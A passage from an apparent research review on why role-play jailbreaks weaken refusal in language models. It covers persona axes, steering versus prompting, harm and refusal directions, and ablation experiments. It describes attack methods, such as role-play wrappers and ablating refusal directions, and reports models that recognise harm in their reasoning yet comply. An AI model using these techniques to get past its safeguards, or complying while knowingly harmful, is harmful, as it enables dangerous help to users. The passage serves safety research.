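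Suppose the ordinary assistant is at (5, 0), the angel at (1, 3) and the demon at (1, −3), and the axis is again (1, 0). The angel and the demon both have a projection of 1, because they differ only in the second entry, which doesn't affect the projection. A safety monitor that measured only the projection would therefore raise the same alarm for both.

Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona allows a model to take on harmful traits. Their data support this but don't show that leaving the persona is enough to make a model unsafe. That also depends on which character the model adopts.

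Even the finding that models near the assistant end are safe may not hold during an attack. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information. Qwen's projection fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations, the projection was back in the normal range for the assistant, yet Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in only half of the reruns. This single conversation suggests that the projection partly reflects the kind of reply the model is writing, since assistants typically write explanations, and an explanation of something illegal is still an explanation.

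### Persona drift

Models can also move away from the assistant persona when nobody is attacking them, which researchers call persona drift. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant while helping with code or writing. They moved away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed the two of them were uncovering a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously.

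The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before, although the latest message also depends on the earlier conversation.

The axis therefore measures how closely the current reply resembles the assistant's usual replies, which is more temporary than a persona in Beckmann and Butlin's sense. It doesn't measure malice, and a low projection doesn't mean the assistant persona has disappeared. In Danilov and colleagues' role-play experiment, features that induce the assistant's characteristic traits were still active in about 57% of samples on average during role play, compared with 82% when the model answered as itself.

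*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, whereas Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding. *ContextEcho* used much longer sessions and measured behaviour, not activations. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they presented themselves, and a single reminder largely restored the assistant's usual manner. A model could change in these ways and still refuse harmful requests.

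### Personas set by prompts and by steering

Researchers often treat steering as a stand-in for prompting. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by using both methods to give models the same personalities. They defined 25 personalities using the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They set each one either with a system prompt of about 50 words or by adding vectors for the relevant traits to the model's activations, then tested the models on about 380 prompts from safety benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers.

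| Model | Personality set by prompt | Personality set by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 3.5 |

On Llama, which personalities were dangerous depended on whether the researchers used prompting or steering. A conscientious and agreeable personality produced unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when a prompt described it and 81.8% of the time when steering created it. The steering rate was the highest of any personality, including one that combined manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. The reversal remained after the researchers adjusted the steering so that the personality showed about as strongly in ordinary answers as it did with a prompt.

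Steering and prompting also produced different activations. At the layers most relevant to safety, personality prompts with and without example dialogues produced similar activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.83–0.92. Activations from steering had a cosine similarity of only 0.11–0.20 with those from prompting. Adding a trait vector evidently does not put the model in the same state as describing the trait in a prompt.

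This problem affects any argument that infers the effect of a role-play prompt from steering alone. One example is Zhong and Li's experiment on the same Llama model, in which steering towards a compliant persona removed nearly all refusals. Lu and colleagues' jailbreak test is less affected, because it used a prompt to create the character and steering to counter it. Still, steering towards the assistant may put a model in a state that no ordinary conversation produces, and harmful answers could become rarer for that reason.

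Llama gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time without a personality prompt and 41.4% of the time when the prompt described someone low in conscientiousness, which means careless and unreliable but not a criminal or a machine without rules. The personalities ranked similarly by danger across the four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96.

If role-play attacks work by changing the model's persona, the danger should depend on what kind of person the prompt describes, and these results match that prediction. They also fit instruction following, since a model could take a description of a careless person as an instruction to answer carelessly. Testing other behaviour would help decide between the two explanations, because a model that had become careless should also make more mistakes in arithmetic, for example.

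### A second persona in the same model

If a role-play attack works by changing the character that answers, another character in the same model might be unaffected. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) built models that can be used to check this. They trained an "honest persona" into a small set of extra weights, which stay inactive while the main model answers. The weights then switch on, and the honest persona reads the whole conversation, including any attack, and marks the answer as a pass or a fail.

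An automated attacker then tried role-play and other jailbreaks on Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The researchers counted the honest persona as broken if the main model produced harmful content and the review passed it. This never happened in 30 attempts aimed only at the main model. When the attacker targeted the honest persona directly, it succeeded after four attempts on average. Adding a short statement about jailbreaking to the text that starts the review let Qwen's honest persona withstand 50 attempts, but similar changes did not help Gemma's.

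The result fits the idea that an attack affects only the character it addresses. However, some of the 30 attempts may have failed to get a harmful answer from the main model, and those would not have tested the honest persona. The honest persona also has a different task, which is to judge an answer the main model has already been persuaded to give, and it was trained to find faults. A separate safety classifier reading the same conversation might have resisted the 30 attempts just as well.

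A closer test would make both personas assistants. Researchers could train each one into its own set of extra weights, use a role-play prompt to get one to answer harmful requests, and then switch to the other partway through the conversation. If the second assistant refused the next harmful request with the role-play prompt still in its context, the attack would have changed only the first.

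## When role play succeeds, does the model still recognise the request as harmful?

A role-play prompt might keep the model from recognising that a request is harmful, or the model might recognise the harm and answer anyway. The persona and competing-objectives accounts both allow for the second possibility. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure how the model represents harm separately from whether it is about to refuse.

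### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two tokens: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. The model has read the entire request by both points. But when the researchers left out the closing markers, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal often forms while the model processes those markers.

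The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. At each token, they found one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the prompt, both kinds of exception were closer to the opposite cluster. The activations therefore tracked harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt.

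The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". When the researchers steered it along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed to "Certainly". When they steered it along the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No".

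The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, because a direction that only produced refusals would not make the model answer "Certainly". The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction. A reader commenting on the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked whether answering "No" counts as a refusal. The reply was that the refusal direction may work fairly shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. In that case, it would favour "No" even if it also made the model judge the request more harmful.

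Zhao and colleagues also found that, on jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was weak overall but the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. But Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the answer begins. So we can't assume that role play leaves the harm signal intact.

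### Refusal may need several directions

Measuring refusal is also harder than the phrase "the refusal direction" suggests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions without averaging activations. They adjusted a random vector until it controlled refusal as Arditi and colleagues' direction does, while changing ordinary replies as little as possible.

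In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone consists of every vector of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and at least one λ is above zero. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that ablating them could jailbreak the model, although more of the samples worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

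Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They then used a stricter test, in which ablating one direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to passing this test and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together jailbroke the model more often than ablating the standard direction. The researchers had trained them all on the same target answers, so the number of separate mechanisms remains uncertain.

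A role-play prompt could therefore lower activation along one refusal direction and leave others active. Researchers who measured only that direction would overestimate how much of the refusal signal the prompt had removed.

### Following the harm signal through a role-play prompt

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request from two standard sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping the topic, grammatical form and requested format the same. They then measured how far the activations for the two versions differed, so they didn't need to choose a refusal direction in advance. Role play changes activations in many ways unrelated to harm, and subtracting one version's activations from the other's removes much of this unrelated change.

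They wrote four role-play prompts, which cast the model as an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a member of a security-testing team and a historian of security breaches. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Without role play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With role play, the refusal rate averaged across the four prompts was between 0% and 10.4%.

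Let r be the average difference between the harmful and harmless versions without role play, and δ the same difference with role play. The projection score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong along its original direction as before, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction.

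Suppose r = (4, 3), whose squared length is 25. If role play changes the difference at the request to (3, 2.5), the score is (3 × 4 + 2.5 × 3) / 25 = 0.78. If r is the same where the answer begins, but role play changes the difference there to (1, −0.5), the score is (1 × 4 − 0.5 × 3) / 25 = 0.10. This second difference is less than a quarter as long as r and points in a different direction. The real differences where the answer begins shrank and changed direction in much the same way.

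Chowdhury and colleagues took one score over the tokens of the request and another over the markers between the request and the answer. On AdvBench, in the last quarter of the layers, successful role play scored 0.75–0.80 over the request and 0.09–0.14 over the markers. When the model still refused, the score over the markers was 0.26–0.30. These figures cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, which refused some requests under role play and so allowed a comparison.

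The harm scores measured at the request were about the same whether the model went on to refuse or not, so a weaker harm signal there can't explain why some attacks succeeded and others failed. Where the answer begins, the scores did differ between the two groups. But even when the models refused, more than two thirds of the normal difference had disappeared. Role play weakened the signal almost everywhere, and the models tended to keep refusing where it weakened the signal less.

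The researchers call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. They also found it on HarmBench, with automatically generated role-play prompts, and in Llama-3.1-70B under the security-testing wrapper. In the Llama test, the scores for successful attacks averaged 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer.

The measurements don't establish that a signal is lost between the request and the answer, although the term suggests it. A language model processes text in order, so text placed after the request can't affect the activations at the request. The wrappers put many of their instructions after the request, where they could weaken the signal only at later tokens. Part of the contrast between the two positions therefore follows from the processing order.

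A high score for the difference at the request could also partly reflect vocabulary rather than harm, because the harmful and harmless versions contain different words, and those words stay the same under role play. A better test would be to interrupt a successful role-play attack with Zhao and colleagues' question about whether the request could cause harm, and see whether the model still answers "Certainly".

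For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests came with a system message calling the model a helpful assistant, but the role-play prompts did not. The missing message could account for some of the change. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and its scores were still 0.80 at the request and 0.11 where the answer begins.

### Putting the signal back

If the weakened signal causes the harmful answers, restoring it should make the model refuse again. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference, r − δ, to the activations just before the answer. With the best settings, the refusal rate reached 100% in several cases. But in Qwen3, the same kind of repair raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points under the security-testing wrapper and by only 0.2 under the military one.

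They also removed the original difference from plain harmful requests, and models then failed to refuse up to 96.8% of the time. The strongest results came from settings that reversed the difference rather than deleting it. In both experiments, the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had used to build them, and reported the best results from many layers and strengths. The results still show that the activations just before the answer can control refusal, but the effects are probably smaller than reported.

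In a further test, the researchers measured the average shift that adding a scenario caused, then reversed it on requests they had not used to measure it. The attack success rate fell by between 13.2 points in Qwen3 and 71.7 in Gemma. However, refusals of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Gemma, reversing the shift mostly made the model refuse everything, so it did not restore a response to harm in particular.

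A narrower edit to Llama was more selective. Three attention heads in one layer seemed to carry much of the scenario's effect, so Chowdhury and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those the heads produced without the scenario. The attack success rate fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. Arditi and colleagues had also found that a gibberish suffix worked partly through attention heads, so attention heads are a plausible place to look for a mechanism. But Chowdhury and colleagues could not establish what the three heads respond to. They first suspected a distinction between carrying out an activity and analysing it, but just rewording the analysis instruction also changed the results.

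### How much does the role itself contribute?

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into three parts. The role text gives the model an identity and an assignment, the scenario presents the request as part of a situation, and the instructions set out the task, rules and answer format. They tested all eight combinations on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, this time handling system messages the same way throughout. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

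| Parts present | Attack success rate (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Role text | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Role text and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Role text and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the attack success rate by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the role text to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

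That last figure makes the role look less important than it is, because the role text comes last, when most requests already succeed. Added to the scenario alone, it contributed 31.2 points in the three models of the table. A fairer measure averages a part's contribution over all six orders in which the three parts could be added. The role text comes first in two of these orders, last in two, and second in one after each of the other parts, which gives

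$$\frac{3.8 + 14.4}{3} + \frac{31.2 + 24.5}{6} \approx 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same calculation gives about 24 points for the scenario and 27 for the instructions. So the role text accounts for a little under a quarter of the total 66-point rise.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that role-play prompts work mainly because of the assigned role. The role text had very little effect alone, and the other two parts succeeded 65.8% of the time without it. Wei and colleagues had already suspected that the role was not the main reason the best-known role-play prompt worked.

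These results are still consistent with the persona account if "persona" means a state inside the model. A scenario and instructions can imply a character without naming one, just as a reader can guess who wrote a military briefing. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure any persona direction, so we don't know which parts of the prompts moved the models away from the assistant persona.

The roles were also respectable professions. In the models Lu and colleagues studied, consultants and reviewers lay near the assistant end of the axis, so telling a model that it is an analyst may hardly change its persona, while telling it that it is a villain might change it more.

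The figure for the role text is also the least reliable of the three. The judging process marked about 16% of the replies as uncertain. If all the uncertain and unclassified replies were counted in the way that most distorted each result, the scenario and instructions would still raise the attack success rate, but adding the role text to both could change it by anything from −26.5 to +46.3 points. Such an extreme error is unlikely, but the estimate of 12.4 points is less precise than it appears.

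Some of the harm may have come from the wrappers themselves. In the steering experiments, with the scenario and instructions present, the judge classed 32% to 43% of replies to the *harmless* counterparts as harmful, depending on the model. Chowdhury and colleagues couldn't tell whether these replies gave real harmful help, contained ambiguous material about defence, or were misclassified by the judge. If much of the harm was real, the wrappers were partly requests for harmful content in their own right, a problem that also affects Shah and colleagues' character prompts.

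### Heroes and villains

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, tested the villains that Chowdhury and colleagues left out. They took 80 characters from an existing benchmark, 20 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Superman to villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five suitable harmful tasks from a collection of prompts that use persuasion. In one condition they only assigned the model a character, and in another they also rewrote the task as a scene from that character's world. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

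| Character | Qwen3-32B, character only | Qwen3-32B, with scene | DeepSeek-V3.2, character only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 40 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Flawed but good | 40 | 27 | 21 | 27 |
| Egoist | 77 | 84 | 70 | 78 |
| Villain | 90 | 86 | 75 | 84 |

Without a character, the rates were 58% for Qwen and 46% for DeepSeek. Assigning a villain character raised Qwen's rate by 32 points and DeepSeek's by 29, while assigning a paragon lowered them by 18 and 32. Rewriting the task as a scene usually had a smaller effect. For villains, it lowered Qwen's rate by 4 points and raised DeepSeek's by 9.

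Here the character mattered more than the scenario, the reverse of what Chowdhury and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that "Voldemort" comes with a well-known moral outlook, while "intelligence officer" is only a job. The comparison between heroes and villains is imperfect because they received different tasks, though the researchers tried to control for this by swapping tasks between the two groups.

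The results for the paragons are also evidence against the idea that role play weakens refusal in general, since playing a hero made both models safer than playing no character. Like the results for personality prompts, this is consistent with either a change of persona or instruction following.

### Acknowledging the risk and complying

Four of the eight models in Qin and colleagues' study wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers had another model check whether they identified the request as harmful, illegal or against policy in that reasoning. When playing villains in a rewritten scene, the four models did so in 54–93% of cases. The highest figure came from gpt-oss-20b, which seldom stayed in character, so when it recognised the risk, it often refused or dropped the role.

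The results for the other models are more informative, because these models acknowledged the risk and still complied in at least about half of cases. Qwen3-32B acknowledged the risk in 66% of cases and complied in 86%. These add up to 152%, so it must have done both in at least 52% of cases. The same calculation gives at least 48% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The models' reasoning also usually included a justification for complying. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek, about 90% or more of the villain cases included an argument that the model had to comply to stay faithful to the character. This sounds more like an actor following directions than a villain pursuing its own ends, and it fits the competing-objectives account well. But the judge's definition also covered arguments from the character's own goals, so the count mixes two kinds of argument. Separating them would be useful, because a model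 that had fully adopted a villain's outlook would have little reason to mention the need to stay in character.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning isn't a direct record of what happens inside it. A judge that saw only the reasoning predicted whether the model would comply, with 93.5% agreement, so the reasoning was at least closely connected to the answer. A model could still mention risks out of habit, without this affecting what it does next.

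A model can play a villain and still refuse harmful requests. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 180 examples in which characters refuse for reasons of their own, such as a thief's professional pride, along with some ordinary role play. On new cases with characters it had seen in training, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 8.6%, and the model scored 0.98 out of 1 for staying in character. With characters it had not seen, the rate fell from 7.8% to 4.4%. Refusal can therefore be trained separately from the character the model shows in its text.

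## Does a change of persona switch refusal off?

Even if refusal doesn't depend on the character in the text, it could depend on a persona represented inside the model. Researchers have tested this by steering models along persona directions and counting refusals. An early experiment changed the model's representation of the user rather than its own persona.

### The user's persona

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied whether Llama 2 13B chat answers harmful requests more readily for some users than for others. They built a vector for each of several user traits, such as selfish, altruistic and law-abiding, and steered the model by adding or subtracting it at layer 13. Because the models refused all the original requests, the researchers had another model reword them to be less blatant. Without steering, Llama answered 39% of 100 reworded requests, about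 a tenth of which had become harmless.

Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the rate to 52%. Describing the user in words worked less well. Most antisocial descriptions made the model answer less often, but only one favourable description, "curious", clearly made it answer more often. The researchers speculate that the model is suspicious of users who praise themselves.

They then inserted the steered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. Subtracting selfishness made the explanations more charitable. For example, the model explained a request for misinformation about a current event as a thought experiment to encourage critical thinking. The steering therefore seems to work partly by changing how the model interprets the request, whereas a model playing a villain may recognise the harm and help anyway.

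The selfish vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the researchers' refusal vector, so subtracting it was close to subtracting refusal. Part of this similarity came from the yes-or-no questions they used to build the vectors, since vectors built towards "yes" resembled each other whatever their meaning. Subtracting the refusal vector itself raised the response rate only to about 42%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the user's persona works better than their direct attempts to control refusal, but their refusal vector, built from statements about declining to answer, was evidently weak. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found in the same year controlled refusal far more strongly.

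### A compliant persona

Zhong and Li changed the model's own persona by editing its activations. They wrote eight system prompts that told the model to answer every question fully and directly, and eight that told it to withhold information, deflect or refuse. They then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token before the reply, and used it as a "compliant persona" direction. When they added this direction at layer 20 and gave each model 313 harmful requests without any role-play prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

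The simplest explanation would be cancellation, in which the added vector points against the refusal direction and subtracts from it. If the researchers add a vector v with strength α, the projection onto the refusal direction changes by

$$\Delta = \alpha\,\lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If they were exactly opposed, the cosine would be −1 and the whole length of the added vector would count against refusal. In fact, the cosine at layer 20 was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the directions are nearly at right angles. Only 18% of the added length counts against refusal in Llama, which would be a very inefficient way to cancel it.

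However, a long enough vector can cancel a signal even at such an angle. If the refusal projection is normally 3 and the added vector is 15 long, a cosine of −0.18 lowers the projection by 2.7, to 0.3. Zhong and Li did not report how far their steering lowered the projection, so the angle is evidence against simple cancellation but doesn't rule it out.

The compliant persona direction and the refusal direction are both nearly orthogonal to the Assistant Axis, which separates a model's default character from other roles. The compliant persona direction had a cosine of +0.10 with the axis in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen, so steering a model along it moves the model slightly toward the assistant rather than away from it. The refusal direction had cosines of −0.12 and −0.06, so moving a model away from the assistant would slightly raise its projection onto the refusal direction at that layer. If leaving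 the assistant persona weakens refusal in these models, it must do so through later processing.

### Taking the refusal part out of a steering vector

A more direct test for cancellation is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction and steer with the rest. If the vector worked only by cancelling refusal, steering with the rest should not make the model less safe.

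Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, did this for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models. Their results appear at first to favour cancellation. Under an attack that dictates how the answer begins, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on attack success in five of the six models. This angle mattered more than how bad the trait sounds. For example, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights generally made models refuse more.

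But removing the part of the vector along the refusal direction shrank the effect by only about 15–25% in those five models. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of the vector may affect other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the part they removed. Either would explain why the angle predicts the effect so well even though the removed part directly accounts for so little of it.

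Two of the same researchers extended this work in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), which includes both models that Zhong and Li used. They searched for a single direction to remove from each steering vector so that the model would refuse harmful requests again, still show the steered trait, and still answer harmless questions. The traits were corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over these traits and seven attack conditions.

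| Steering vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| Original | 12.5 | 35.0 |
| Refusal direction removed | 10.8 | 33.6 |
| Learned direction removed | 2.3 | 15.7 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid only about 15% of the increase in Llama and 13% in Qwen. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it. With that direction removed, both models still showed the steered trait at least as strongly as before, on average. A model can therefore take on these traits without losing its refusals.

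Qwen's final rate was well below its rate without steering, so the edited vector must have strengthened refusal in that model. The learned direction may therefore have done more than remove the harmful part. Li and Kasneci also did not test the compliant persona, whose trait may be harder to separate from a loss of refusals.

### Removing the persona at later layers

To test whether the persona direction was responsible, Zhong and Li ablated it during steering. Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 20 stays in the total unless something removes it. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

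| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Added, then ablated at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Added, then ablated at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Added, then ablated at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Ablated at layer 18, then added | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Added, random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

The researchers describe the 96.8% at layer 20 as their strongest evidence, but this ablation removes the vector immediately after the steering adds it, so refusals should return whatever the vector does. The result only shows that the model can refuse without its natural activity along this direction. The ablation at layer 18 is even less informative. It happens before the vector is added, so it can't show that layer 18 lies outside the range of layers where the persona matters.

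Layers 22 and 24 are more informative, because by then other layers could have responded to the vector. In Llama, ablating the vector at layer 22 recovered 88% of the lost refusals, so most of the damage was still reversible. At layer 24, ablation recovered only half. Between these layers, the model evidently used the persona direction to change the activations in other ways, which ablation could no longer undo. In Qwen, ablation recovered all of the lost refusals at layer 22 but only 17% at layer 24.

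These results show that a late change can override refusal in these models. They also fit the conclusion that the persona acts after the model has worked out whether to refuse, but the experiment could hardly have found anything else, because the researchers always added the vector at layer 20, where it could only affect later layers. To find out whether a persona normally acts that late, they would also have to add the vector at earlier layers or use a prompt to create the persona.

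The ablation also does not show whether the persona blocks refusal or cancels it. Removing the persona direction also removes the small part of the vector that points against refusal, so refusals would return in either case.

Zhong and Li also tried adding the refusal direction back. At layer 22, this raised Llama's refusals to 42.8% and Qwen's to 69.6%, as we would also expect from cancellation. At layer 14 it failed in both models, but Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding it so early may cause a separate problem.

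The random control is also weaker than it looks. Ablating a random direction leaves nearly all of the persona vector in place, because the two are almost at right angles. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have been more useful. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. Random steering is unlikely to explain a fall in refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%, but it could explain some of the harmful answers.

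### A character or plain compliance?

The compliant direction may represent answering as opposed to not answering, rather than a character. The two sets of system prompts used to build it differ mainly in whether they tell the model to answer, and several of the negative ones explicitly tell it to refuse. We would expect steering along such a direction to reduce refusals.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Externalities* that a vector not based on a persona can have a similar effect. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a short refusing reply and a short compliant one, and derived a vector from the difference. Steering towards compliance raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. Even a vector for writing answers in JSON, a data format, raised the rate in Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. In both cases, steering changed the model's predictions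 most at the first few tokens of the reply, where a model usually starts to refuse or answer.

Zhong and Li's main reply would be that the compliant direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so it isn't just refusal in reverse. But they built their refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, so it may partly represent harm. A direction for willingness to answer could therefore be nearly at right angles to it without representing a character.

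They also found that their method produces recognisable characters for eight other traits. Steering towards a hostile or callous character made the replies more hostile, and steering towards a nurturing or patient one made them more emotionally attentive. However, they used only the compliant direction in the refusal experiments. If steering towards a hostile or evil character also removed refusals, the persona explanation would be much stronger, especially if the prompts defining that character never mentioned refusing.

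### What the steered model wrote

A reply that isn't a refusal may still give no help. Zhong and Li counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusing phrase near the start. They counted each remaining reply as a "bypass" if an automated judge found it harmful and as "degenerate" if not. With steering, 42.2% of Llama's replies were bypasses and 56.2% were degenerate.

The "degenerate" category probably includes sensible, harmless answers and refusals in unusual words, although the researchers say that degenerate replies are typically incoherent or off-topic. Without any steering, 25.9% of Qwen's replies were "degenerate", and an ordinary chat model doesn't write nonsense a quarter of the time. This matters because if 56% of the output was nonsense, the steering may have damaged the model instead of changing its persona. In a separate check, steered Llama gave coherent answers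 to all 50 harmless questions, so the vector had not broken the model in general.

The bypass figure is also uncertain. Another judge rated how much harmful information each reply contained, from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant the reply gave at least one specific detail that would help carry out the request. Steered Llama averaged 0.61, so at most about 30% of its replies could have scored 2 or more. When the researchers also added the refusal direction at layer 14, a safety classifier flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, but their average information score was only 0.01, so the classifier was evidently flagging many replies that contained nothing useful. The steering clearly stopped Llama from refusing, but far fewer of the refusals became replies that gave real harmful help.

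### Suppressing the persona during role play

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, intervened while a role-play attack was running, which Zhong and Li did not do. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a summary that it updates at every token. Most language models are instead transformers, which use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens.

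They defined the persona direction as the change that role-play text makes to the model's activations on a harmful request. They then suppressed this direction, amplified the refusal direction, or did both. They also tried this on Mistral-7B with a stronger attack that casts the model as a Machiavellian character. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba, role play | Mistral, stronger attack |
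|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 97.0 |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5 | 96.0 |
| Refusal amplified | 38.0 | 77.0 |
| Both | 17.5 | 5.0 |

Suppressing the persona alone made almost no difference to refusals in either model, which suggests that the persona was not the only thing holding refusal back. Suppressing it had a much larger effect when the researchers also amplified refusal. If each intervention had multiplied the odds of a successful attack by a fixed factor, the two together would have left success rates of about 35% in Falcon-Mamba and 71% in Mistral, but the observed rates were far lower.

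A related test on Falcon-Mamba, which only amplified refusal, suggests why. In that test, 169 of 200 replies opened with a refusal or disclaimer, up from 13, but some then gave the harmful answer anyway. Bosco and Srinivasan think the role-play text keeps restoring the character as the model writes. On this view, amplifying refusal gets the model to start refusing, and suppressing the persona helps it continue but can't start a refusal on its own.

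This is the best evidence here that a persona direction contributes to a real role-play attack, but the name "persona" may again be too specific. The direction captures everything the role-play text adds on average, including its instructions and style, so competing objectives could also explain the drift.

The repair also doesn't work in every model. With the role-play prompt used on Falcon-Mamba, both interventions together lowered Mistral's rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%. The method failed in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and in Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers.

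### Why the angle changes sign

The cosine between the persona and refusal directions seemed to depend on the architecture. It was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6, but +0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.74 in Mistral. A positive cosine means that the role-play text moves the activations further along the refusal direction, which is odd for an attack that succeeds.

Most of the difference comes from where Bosco and Srinivasan took the measurements. In the models that aren't transformers, they measured each layer's new output before it joined the residual stream. In the transformers, they measured the residual stream itself, which also contains everything earlier layers have added. When they measured the new output of the attention layers instead, the cosines in Llama and Mistral were between −0.11 and +0.17. With so few models, we can't tell whether the remaining difference comes from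 the architecture or the training.

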